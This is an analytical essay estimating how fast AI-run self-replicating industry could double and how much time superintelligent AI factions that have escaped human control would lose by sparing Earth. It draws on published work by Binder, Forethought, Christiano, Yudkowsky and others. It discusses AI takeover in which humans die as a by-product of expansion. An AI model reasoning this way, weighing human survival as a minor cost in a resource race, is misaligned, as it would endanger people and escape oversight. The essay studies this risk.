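# Industrial doubling times and the delay cost of giving up Earth's resources

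## The claim that leaving Earth alone costs an AI almost no time

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines, factories and power plants that together can build copies of all their own parts without human labour. Nobody has built one. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) take the idea seriously because AI systems able to do all human work, manual and mental, would supply workers, the one input that factories cannot manufacture today. Such an industry would grow by repeated doubling. In time it could spread from Earth to the rest of the Solar System, where most of the matter and nearly all of the sunlight are.

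Suppose that superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems far more capable than people at almost every task, have escaped human control and begun to expand industry of this kind. Suppose also that they form several competing factions, where a faction is one system, or a group acting together, that controls its own industry. One faction considers leaving Earth's matter, and the sunlight that falls on Earth, to the humans who live there, perhaps because it cares about them slightly or expects some reward for sparing them. It would then reach each industrial size a little later than it otherwise would have, and this lost time is the delay cost. Several writers have argued that the delay cost is tiny. It is harder to say whether it is also too small to matter in a contest with a rival.

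To spare Earth, an AI would have to actively protect it. A large industry in space would probably include a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light, and Earth would freeze unless the builders left a gap for it. Heavy industry on Earth's own surface would instead overheat the planet. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks three ways an AI could keep people alive. Preserving Earth, the option that matters for the delay cost, is the most demanding. Keeping people alive in a shelter is less demanding, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains is the least.

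### Growth by doubling

Growth is exponential when the amount added in each period is a fixed proportion of what already exists. Factories that build factories behave this way, since twice as many of them turn out twice as many new ones. The doubling time, written T, is the time in which productive capacity doubles. Economists more often quote the growth rate, the continuous rate of growth per year, and T is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate. An industry that starts at size N₀ has, after a time t, the size

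N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A small example (own calculation, with invented inputs) shows why a modest loss can cause only a short delay. Faction A starts with 1,000 factories and faction B with 990, and both counts double every year. Ten years later A has 1,024,000 factories and B has 1,013,760. The gap has grown from 10 factories to 10,240, but B is still exactly 1 percent smaller than A and about five days behind, as it was at the start. That delay is log₂(1,000/990), or 0.0145, of a doubling time. If both industries doubled every month, the delay would be the same fraction of a doubling time, or about ten and a half hours.

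### The argument, step by step

Nobody in the debate sets out the whole argument in order. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. Once AI supplies the labour, industry can copy itself.
2. That industry doubles quickly.
3. Earth is a small part of the matter and sunlight available to it.
4. Giving up Earth therefore costs a faction a small fraction of one doubling.
5. A delay that small could not decide a race between factions.

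Economic research gives the claim about copying some support. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from the others. Steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics; a factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. If labour were free, growth would be limited only by how fast this whole stock of materials, machinery and factories could reproduce itself.

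An industry can copy itself quickly only if it makes all of its own essential components. If it cannot make one, say an advanced computer chip, its growth falls to the pace at which somebody else supplies it. Machinery is 1.1 percent of current US output but 17.1 percent in the mix of industries that Binder finds would grow fastest, so an AI that inherited the present economy would have to rebuild it before the economy could copy itself well. Binder's tables also describe only industry on Earth. The claim depends on an industry that can also copy itself in space, for which no such tables exist.

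"Quickly" has to mean quickly compared with the length of the contest. Estimates of T range from about a year, which Binder calculates for today's production methods with automated labour, to the days or weeks that Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, think possible in *The Industrial Explosion*. Any fast rate requires that owners reinvest most of what they produce, that supplies of energy and raw materials keep pace, and that construction times are short. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every ten months, capital tied up in a two-year building project forgoes more than a doubling of output before the project opens. Biology shows that copying can be much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives duckweed as an example, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. However, duckweed takes what it needs from the surrounding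 water and air, and doesn't have to manufacture materials such as steel.

Fast doubling helps the argument less than one might expect. It shortens the wait needed to make up a given percentage, as the factory example shows, but it also increases the growth lost to any fixed delay. A month's delay to move equipment off Earth loses a twelfth of a doubling if T is a year, and a full doubling if T is a month.

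Earth holds a small part of the Solar System's resources, but on the first day every factory, mine and launch site is on Earth. One commenter under a 2023 post by Nate Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, objected that mining an asteroid at present costs billions and yields nothing of value, so nobody can assume access to the rest of the Solar System. Another thought that Mercury alone held enough material for a Dyson swarm, but added that Earth's existing infrastructure might be worth more intact than as scrap. An AI can treat Earth as a small share of its resources only if it has working industry elsewhere by the time it does without Earth. Until then, nearly everything it has is on Earth.

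### Three different losses

The inference from a small share to a small fraction of a doubling is ambiguous because a faction that gives up Earth can lose in three ways.

- It can end with a smaller final total, which means less energy and matter once it has put everything within reach to use.
- It can begin with a smaller seed, the stock of industry from which growth starts in a given place, and so reach every later size late by the same fixed time.
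- It can grow at a slower rate, in which case it falls further behind for as long as the difference lasts.

Faction B, with its 990 factories, had a smaller seed, which is the case that best suits the argument. Slower growth is far more damaging. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose economies could both grow at a rate of 0.80 per year. One reinvests everything and the other only half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. After ten years the ratio passes 50 (own calculation, assuming that the second country grows at 0.40 per year throughout). The argument's first three steps don't rule out this kind of loss. If sparing Earth permanently slowed the rate of copying, even slightly, the delay would grow without limit. A slowdown that ends, for instance when industry leaves Earth's surface, causes only a fixed delay.

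A smaller final total is hard to express as lost time. A faction with access to 99 percent of the Sun's output never reaches 100 percent by waiting. The loss becomes a delay only if the faction can make up the missing part by continuing to grow elsewhere, such as around other stars.

People easily confuse these losses. A later commenter under Soares's post argued that an AI which used less planetary material would build fewer Von Neumann probes (spacecraft that copy themselves), so its expansion would start more slowly and its growth rate would be lower at any given time. Starting with fewer probes means a smaller seed and fewer new probes each year, but each probe still takes just as long to copy itself, so neither the doubling time nor the delay changes.

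The last step, from saying that the delay is small to saying that it would not decide a race, assumes that small differences in strength do not decide conflicts. Calculating Earth's share of resources cannot establish this. The relevant quantity is the lead ratio, one faction's industrial capacity divided by its rival's at the same moment, which is about 1.01 in the factory example. A 1 percent advantage might matter in a long war of attrition between otherwise equal sides, but probably not in a contest settled by luck or a technical breakthrough. The step also assumes that no rival seizes what the faction left alone. If one does, it gains a planet's worth of resources and the humans are no better off.

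### How the debate developed

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2023 post that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would not leave them alone. It could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and would take the latter whenever that yielded more energy than collecting it used. Extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking, its designs or its probes, letting it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made the same point in a question session for the podcast *Bankless* (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), saying that an AI that consumed the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface would get to colonise the universe slightly earlier. He accepted that an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare them,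 but thought that getting it to care a little is as hard as getting it to care completely.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of the view that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth, replied to Soares by treating the effect of keeping Earth livable as a delay. He judged the resulting loss of resources minuscule for AI society as a whole, so small that even a faint preference for human survival would outweigh it. He also thought that the damage rapid industry would do to Earth's climate mattered much more than the Dyson swarm. But he made an exception for powerful AI systems in conflict with each other. Going a couple of days faster might win one of them a much larger share of the total resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

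Soares answered that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one faction to dominate all the others. If that is easy, the contest ends before industrial growth can affect it much. Christiano's point still applies to any contest that does last. Another commenter noted that Soares wrote throughout of "the AI", as if one system were in charge of the world, and thought this unlikely.

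Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024 with an essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which disputed the claim that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth. He compared such an AI to a billionaire asked for a trifling sum. He argued that leaving a gap in its Dyson swarm would slightly reduce the AI's income, and that it would not accept even that loss without some wish to see humans live. The essay treats the loss as a smaller total, not as a delay, and does not consider rivalry between AIs. Critics in the comment thread complained that it did not address Christiano's argument. One commenter did consider time, reasoning that more energy in the immediate future would let an AI send out more probes sooner and reach more stars before they recede out of range.

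In notes from 2025, Greenblatt asked what fraction of people would die if AIs took over. He argued that industrial expansion would kill everyone as a by-product unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it, but that sparing people would slow the expansion so little that a very weak motive could be enough. It might not be enough if an AI were so impatient that even a short delay mattered greatly to it, if it were irrational or mistaken, or if it never got around to so minor a priority. It might also not be enough if several AIs were caught in a massive industrial race that they could not coordinate to stop, and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it. Christiano's version of this exception requires only a few days' difference in speed. Neither worked out how a delay of that length would lead to a large loss of resources.

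## How fast self-replicating industry could double

Stating the delay cost in doublings requires a value for T. Nobody can measure T yet, because no industry copies itself without human workers. Researchers have instead estimated it from records of present-day industry, the energy needed to make materials, and the speed at which living things multiply.

### Calculating a growth rate from input-output tables

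The most detailed estimate comes from Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he calculates how fast the US economy could build more of itself if labour were free.

1. The 2017 input-output tables give, for each of 398 industries, the value of everything the industry uses up per dollar of output.
2. Government statistics on fixed assets give the equipment and buildings that an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on, which raises the total stock of capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
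3. The same statistics give the rate of wear. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value each year, structures 2 to 4 percent.
4. Whatever output remains after industry has replaced its used-up inputs and worn-out equipment goes into new capital. Binder looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow together at the same rate.

The resulting rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest at which an economy can keep growing when it reinvests all its output. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. In symbols, let x be the list of outputs of all the industries. Let the matrix A hold the inputs they use up, D the replacement of worn capital, and B the capital they need, each per unit of output. If nobody consumes or exports anything, then

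x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt).

When every industry grows at the same rate g, dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes (x − Ax − Dx) = gBx. The Von Neumann rate is the only value of g for which this equation has a solution with positive output in every industry.

As a simplified example, suppose a single industry makes everything, including its own machines. It uses up 40 percent of its output as inputs, spends 10 percent on replacing worn machines, and needs 80 cents' worth of machines for each dollar of annual output. Half its output is left for expansion, so it grows at a rate of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 per year, and doubles every 1.1 years (own calculation, with invented figures).

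With free labour and US plants running as they do now, Binder's rate is 0.61 per year, which also gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. Running the plants longer raises the rate because the same machines produce more. The rate reaches 0.85 if every plant works around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, and 1.38 if no machine ever stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these last two rates, since tools would still wear out and equipment would need time to cool.

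The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables and found doubling times including 1.8 years for Germany, 1.3 for the United States and 1.0 for France. The average was 1.3 years without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considered unreliable. He could not find good data for China, but in a reply to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he said he expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labour.

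### Labour costs, depletion and delays

AI labour has a cost, because the industry has to build the robots and computers that replace its workers. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. Working around the clock, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour and pay for itself in about six weeks. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a single server could replace more than a hundred workers. These costs lower the growth rate at emergency hours only from 0.85 to 0.79.

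However, Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article for general readers, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but this seems inconsistent with his own table.

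Depletion slows growth because miners take the best deposits first. If an ore contains half as much copper, a mine must process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder finds that metal depletion would make little difference over the first several doublings, since the fastest-growing economy relies mainly on steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Oil is a more serious problem because about half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and he calculates that building an economy five times the present size would take more oil than remains. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

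An industry that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. At emergency hours, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using projected costs for 2030. He has conceded in the comments that four hours of storage isn't enough, so on his figures an all-solar economy would take at least 1.5 years to double, even before any construction delays (own calculation). Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. His main estimate, however, includes a much milder allowance for both depletion and electrification, which lowers the rate only to 0.70.

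An AI indifferent to people could keep burning coal, whereas one that wanted to keep the planet livable could not do so for long. Sparing Earth could therefore slow growth, but only while the industry was still on Earth and had no better source of energy. Forethought guesses that resource shortages will not hold back an industrial explosion, because efficiency, substitution and better mining have always overcome them before. But past economies took decades to double, so they had much more time to find substitutes.

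Delays in construction also reduce the rate, because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. Suppose that an industry would grow at the rate k if new equipment worked at once, but that equipment really takes a time L to come into use. By then the industry is larger by a factor of e^(gL), so the new equipment adds proportionately less to it, and the growth rate is the solution of

g = k × e^(−gL).

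With k at 0.8 per year and a delay of six months, g is 0.59. Doubling k to 1.6 would raise g only to 0.98 (own calculation from Binder's formula). Better machines therefore bring smaller gains once growth is fast, unless construction also speeds up. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so a year is slower than the current best.

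The table gives the results from *The AI Industrial Explosion* at emergency hours and with no downtime at all. Each row includes the allowances in the rows above it.

| Allowance added | Growth rate, emergency hours | Doubling time | Growth rate, no downtime | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.6 years |
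| Mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
| Delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Binder thus estimates that an economy using present methods would double in 9 months to 1.2 years if it reinvested everything. The last row accounts for people consuming part of the output. That row matters less for an AI faction, which would have few consumers to supply unless it chose to support the human population generously.

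None of these rates would apply immediately, because today's economy would have to shift towards machinery and other heavy industry. Binder modelled that shift and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and about two more to double again. A faction that inherited today's factories would therefore grow at well below the long-run rate for several years.

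### Choosing better production methods

Manufacturers chose their present methods to suit expensive workers and low interest rates. In a later part of his series, Binder considers an automated economy that chooses afresh among methods that exist now or once did. His central estimate is that it would grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

Binder is most confident about removing things that only human staff need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. If construction is as fast as the best current examples, that change alone gives a rate of 0.88. AI managers could also bring ordinary plants closer to the productivity of the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant, though he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

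Cheaper and less durable machines would also help. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so most of the money spent on making it durable would be wasted. Because robot labour would cost about 8 percent of a human wage, factories could use more labour and less machinery. All these changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

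Older methods are useful for the same reason. The Von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery and now need more capital for each unit of output. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people but needed less equipment per tonne. When Binder allows the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 in the 97 industries he can compare, and adds most of the other savings, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

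These figures are less certain than the first set. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and Binder has to extrapolate from their results to a fall of more than 90 percent. He also did not recalculate depletion for the new methods. The estimate of four to eight months therefore leaves out an allowance for depletion that the 1.2-year estimate includes, so the true gain from better methods is probably smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

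### Energy payback time

Binder looks at energy, which every industrial process needs, to find out how much faster new technology could make growth. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. A payback time of P limits the growth rate to 1/P, so the panels in this example could double no faster than about once a week, even if nothing else limited their growth.

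With present technology, solar power would be the slowest part of a fully electric economy to reproduce. Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for generation from today's panels, including the factories and suppliers needed to make them. The same calculation gives less than a month for steel and for machine tools.

He then designs a solar power system to multiply as fast as possible. Each panel is a plastic film that robots roll out on the ground and staple down. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystalline material, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With its staples, the panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and it has to last only one year, compared with 25 for a normal panel. Power at night comes from batteries that turn iron ore into iron and then let it oxidise again, and aluminium cables carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. Making all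 this takes 0.90 MJ for each watt of average power delivered, an amount that one watt supplies in 10.4 days.

The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads the cost over decades of output. In one that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced little, so each tonne of metal carries a much larger share of the cost. The payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

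P = P₀ + cg.

Here P₀ is the 10.4 days, and c reflects the energy tied up in the factories. Binder estimates c at 154 days squared. Since g can be at most 1/P, its maximum solves cg² + P₀g = 1, which gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder tries four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long cables. Even if materials take up to 12 days to move from each stage of production to the next, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories need as much capital as today's do, the figure for the version with batteries and long cables is 32 days, so the result doesn't depend heavily on his lighter factory designs.

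However, this is a lower limit on the doubling time of the energy sector, and we can infer little from it about how fast the whole economy would grow. When Binder set the cost of energy to zero in his tables for current technology, the economy's maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel then limited growth. The doubling time fell from about seven months to five and a half (own conversion). Even if its solar panels doubled every two weeks, an industry could still take months to double its stock of machines.

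The design also needs technology that nobody has yet proved at scale. Manufacturers don't mass-produce this kind of perovskite cell, and the battery's main catalyst must last a year but has so far run for only hundreds of hours. At about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

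### From human workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use a rougher method and estimate a similar starting speed, but a much higher speed later. They call their work a rough research note and say they have less confidence in it than usual. The note divides industrial growth after capable AI arrives into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, through more productive workers, better-run firms and a move from office jobs to manual ones. This gain happens once, and growth is not yet self-reinforcing. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, and factories can copy themselves. In the third, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology, very small machines build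 a wide range of structures at close to the limits of physics.

They estimate the initial doubling time of the second stage in two ways. US manufacturing uses capital worth about twice the value it adds in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They think skilled AI management would reduce this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population that quickly would also require building new factories quickly and at great expense, which raises the estimate to one or two years before they allow for cheaper AI labour. Both methods give about a year. The appendix is slightly inconsistent, because it ends by giving the expected doubling time as "a few years".

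Growth would then accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply, since machines that cost half as much to build can multiply twice as fast. Based on past cost data, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. If this pattern never ended, growth would become infinitely fast in six years (own calculation). Something must stop the acceleration before then, and the estimate of the final speed depends on what that is.

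Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that control fairly complex behaviour. They also check whether growth on Earth would last long enough to reach such speeds. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, while 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. That leaves room for a billionfold increase, which on their middle estimate of learning would bring the doubling time down to a few hours. Their fastest case gives less than a second, which suggests that the extrapolation has gone too far.

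Humanoid robots have this much room to grow only because there are so few of them now. The world already uses about 18 terawatts, and could increase that about 550-fold, or nine doublings, before reaching the same 5 percent of sunlight. At the middle rate of learning, nine doublings would shorten T from a year to about six weeks (own calculation, assuming all industry learns at the same rate). Mature industries such as steel and construction may learn more slowly, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow type of capital could hold back the rest.

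### Robots and organisms today

Robot makers already expand quickly, but at very different rates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated production of five kinds of robot. The table compares their figures with those for the animals that Forethought uses and with Binder's figure for microbes.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
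|---|---|
| Yearly production of humanoid robots | 6 months |
| Yearly production of four-legged robots | 10 months |
| Yearly production of drones | 2.7 years |
| Yearly production of wheeled robots | 3.5 years |
| Yearly production of robotic arms | 8 years |
| Rats, in good conditions | 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies, in the best conditions | days |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | a couple of hours |

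The robot figures describe the trend from 2022 to 2025. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid figure because manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most customers wanted them for research or marketing. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are a better guide to a mature product. None of these figures measures self-replication, because human workers make the robots from parts that other companies supply. The paper mostly sets aside robots that build robots.

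Wartime production shows how fast manufacturers can expand production when money and demand are almost unlimited. During the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, a doubling time of about eight months, and synthetic rubber output came to grow 4.65-fold a year, a doubling time of about five months (own conversions). But the government achieved these rates partly by converting car factories and redirecting materials from the rest of the economy, which an industry that has to double all of its parts at once can't do.

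Microbes double all of their parts within hours, but they are only loosely comparable to industry. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid structure together or move energy over long distances. Microbes are fast partly because they are small, and machines could gain some of the same advantage by shrinking. An engineer commenting on Binder's series noted that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as the equipment shrinks, and estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale would double in about five weeks. He accepted that ovens and electric motors don't shrink as well.

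### Objections to fast doubling

Chips and complex machinery are the most serious technical difficulty. Even a table of 398 industries averages over thousands of products, which can hide a shortage of a single essential part. Binder says that vehicles, robots and silicon chips need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than solar panels or bulk metals. He thinks it plausible that they would constrain growth more tightly, but says the size of the effect is harder to work out from first principles.

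Shortages of parts such as robot gearboxes would probably delay growth but not end it. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of these precision gearboxes for its joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could raise supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030, partly because making the gearboxes, unlike making chips, doesn't require clean rooms.

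Chips are harder. Data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it could tolerate very inefficient chip production, but existing chip stocks would not last long if demand doubled every year.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings (own calculation), and he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This reply works well for an economy that people run, but an AI faction that had seized control could not be sure that people would work for it, so even a few such tasks might seriously hinder it.

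Slow adoption and regulation might hold back a human-run economy for years. Binder expects regulation to slow the process, but thinks stopping it would be very hard because the work could move somewhere more permissive. Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with him describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. These obstacles would matter less to AI systems that had escaped human control, because such systems would no longer need permits or customers. Physical processes, such as concrete hardening and furnaces heating up, would still take time.

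The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) judged two earlier reports on AI and rapid growth useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Binder improves on more abstract models by using recorded purchases and equipment. But Vasco Grilo, introducing a podcast with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought that Binder's analyses showed an industrial explosion to be possible and gave very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because a Von Neumann rate is a maximum, reached only if someone coordinates hundreds of industries well enough. Such coordination is more plausible in a contest between superintelligent AIs than in a market economy, though a faction under attack might not manage it either.

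Finally, nobody has built a factory that makes all of its own parts. Davidson and Hadshar reply that no single factory or robot needs to, because they expect a large collection of factories to make parts for one another's machines and so reproduce the collection as a whole. The economy already does this with human labour, which is good evidence that a large enough set of industries can reproduce itself. But that set includes hundreds of industries and relies on roads, power lines and mines that took generations to build. Nobody knows how small it could become and still make everything it needs. The minimum size matters little to a faction that already controls industry on Earth, but a great deal to one that has to start again elsewhere with whatever it can launch.

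## Earth's share of sunlight and matter, converted into time

Faction B, with 1 percent fewer factories than its rival, was about five days behind when both industries doubled every year. The same conversion works for any share. Suppose that sparing Earth leaves a faction's industry smaller by a fraction s than it would otherwise have been, and that the industry grows equally fast either way. To reach the size it would have had, it must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Growing by a factor of two takes one doubling time, so

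delay = T × log₂(1/(1 − s)).

T is the doubling time. The forgone share, s, is the fraction of a stated total that the faction gives up, written as a decimal, so that 1 percent is 0.01. The logarithm, log₂, counts the doublings in a given factor: log₂(2) is 1 and log₂(8) is 3. When s is small, the logarithm is very nearly s divided by 0.69, which gives a simpler form:

delay ≈ 1.44 × s × T.

The simpler form is accurate to about 1 percent for shares up to 2 percent, but it underestimates the delay for large shares. Giving up half of everything causes a delay of exactly one doubling time, whereas the simpler form gives 0.72.

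Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth's share is the area of a disc with Earth's radius, 6,371 km, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 million km. The result agrees with the figure in Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight.

Earth's share of matter depends on which matter we count. Most of the planets' combined mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn, and these elements are not good building materials. In *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, Anders Sandberg roughly estimated that the outer planets hold about 170 × 10²⁴ kg of usable matter and the inner planets about 12 × 10²⁴ kg. Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg. The table gives the delay for each possible total (own calculations).

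| What the faction gives up | Forgone share (s) | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, out of the Sun's whole output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Earth's mass, out of the Sun's mass | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Earth's mass, out of all the planets' mass | 0.22% | 1.2 days | 2.4 hours |
| Earth's mass, out of the planets' usable matter | 3.3% | 18 days | 1.5 days |
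| Earth's mass, out of the inner planets and the Moon | 50% | 1 year | 1 month |

With T at one year, the answer can be anything from a fiftieth of a second to a year, depending on the total.

### Whether sunlight or matter runs out first

Growth is limited by whichever resource runs out first, so the supply of that resource is the total that matters. For a swarm built to collect energy, that resource is sunlight. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a swarm of thin mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass would cover a full sphere at that distance with 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. They thought a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stiffened by struts, was more likely, and this would need much less than half of Mercury. Since Mercury is only about 0.01 percent of the planets' combined mass,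 the faction would run out of sunlight with nearly all of the matter still unused.

Sandberg's lightest design needs even less material. The pressure of sunlight holds its collectors up against the Sun's gravity, so they hover instead of orbiting. At Earth's distance from the Sun, their total mass would be 2.17 × 10²⁰ kg, which is about the mass of the asteroid Pallas and less than 1/27,000 of Earth's.

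Heavier designs could make matter the scarcer resource. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) considers a swarm of silicon solar cells at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, covering 22 percent of the sphere at that distance would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon. Covering the full sphere would therefore take about 5.9 × 10²³ kg, nearly twice the mass of Mercury (own calculation).

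A faction might also want matter for computers or habitats, not just collectors. Wright (2020) reports in *Dyson Spheres* that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the planets could supply a sphere metres thick. Sandberg considers this too high because so much of the matter is hydrogen and helium. He calculates that the planets could supply about 600 kg per square metre for a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, or 42 kg from the inner planets alone. A faction that wanted as much heavy machinery as possible would eventually want Earth too.

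The full doubling in the last row of the table applies only to a faction limited to the inner planets. Fast growth could impose that limit, because cargo from Jupiter takes years to arrive with present spacecraft, and an industry with a T of one month would double dozens of times while it waited. But Mercury, Venus and Mars contain enough material for about 17 of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarms, even if half of it were wasted (own calculation). The faction would therefore lose the doubling only at the end of its growth, long after it had captured all the sunlight.

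*On Eating the Sun* uses a much larger total because it includes the Sun's mass. The essay argues that an advanced AI would take the Sun apart for computing, since the physical limit on a computer's speed and memory rises with the energy contained in its mass, and the Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light-years. Earth's share of that total is three parts in a million. However, this total has little bearing on an early contest, because nobody knows how to dismantle a star and the essay claims only that it will probably happen within 10,000 years.

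### Leaving a gap for Earth

The 0.02 seconds in the table is the delay from giving up only the light that lands on Earth. The builders may have to give up more, depending on how they let that light through. A blog post, *Welfare biology and AI*, compares two arrangements for a swarm at Mercury's distance. In one, a gap covering 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere follows Earth around its orbit, and each collector uses sensors and thrusters to avoid passing in front of the planet. In the other, the builders leave a band permanently open all the way round, in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that no collector has to move aside. The band takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, which means a delay of half an hour if T is one year and two and a half minutes if T is one month.

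Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its face. A gap covering 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere at Mercury's distance would be about 5,000 km across, and people on Earth would see roughly one part in 30,000 of the Sun's face through it. Keeping the whole face in view would take a gap about 860,000 km across, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and the permanent band would have to widen to 0.74 percent of the sphere. If T is one year and the faction lost all the light that passed through, the moving gap would delay it by about ten minutes and the band by nearly four days (own calculations).

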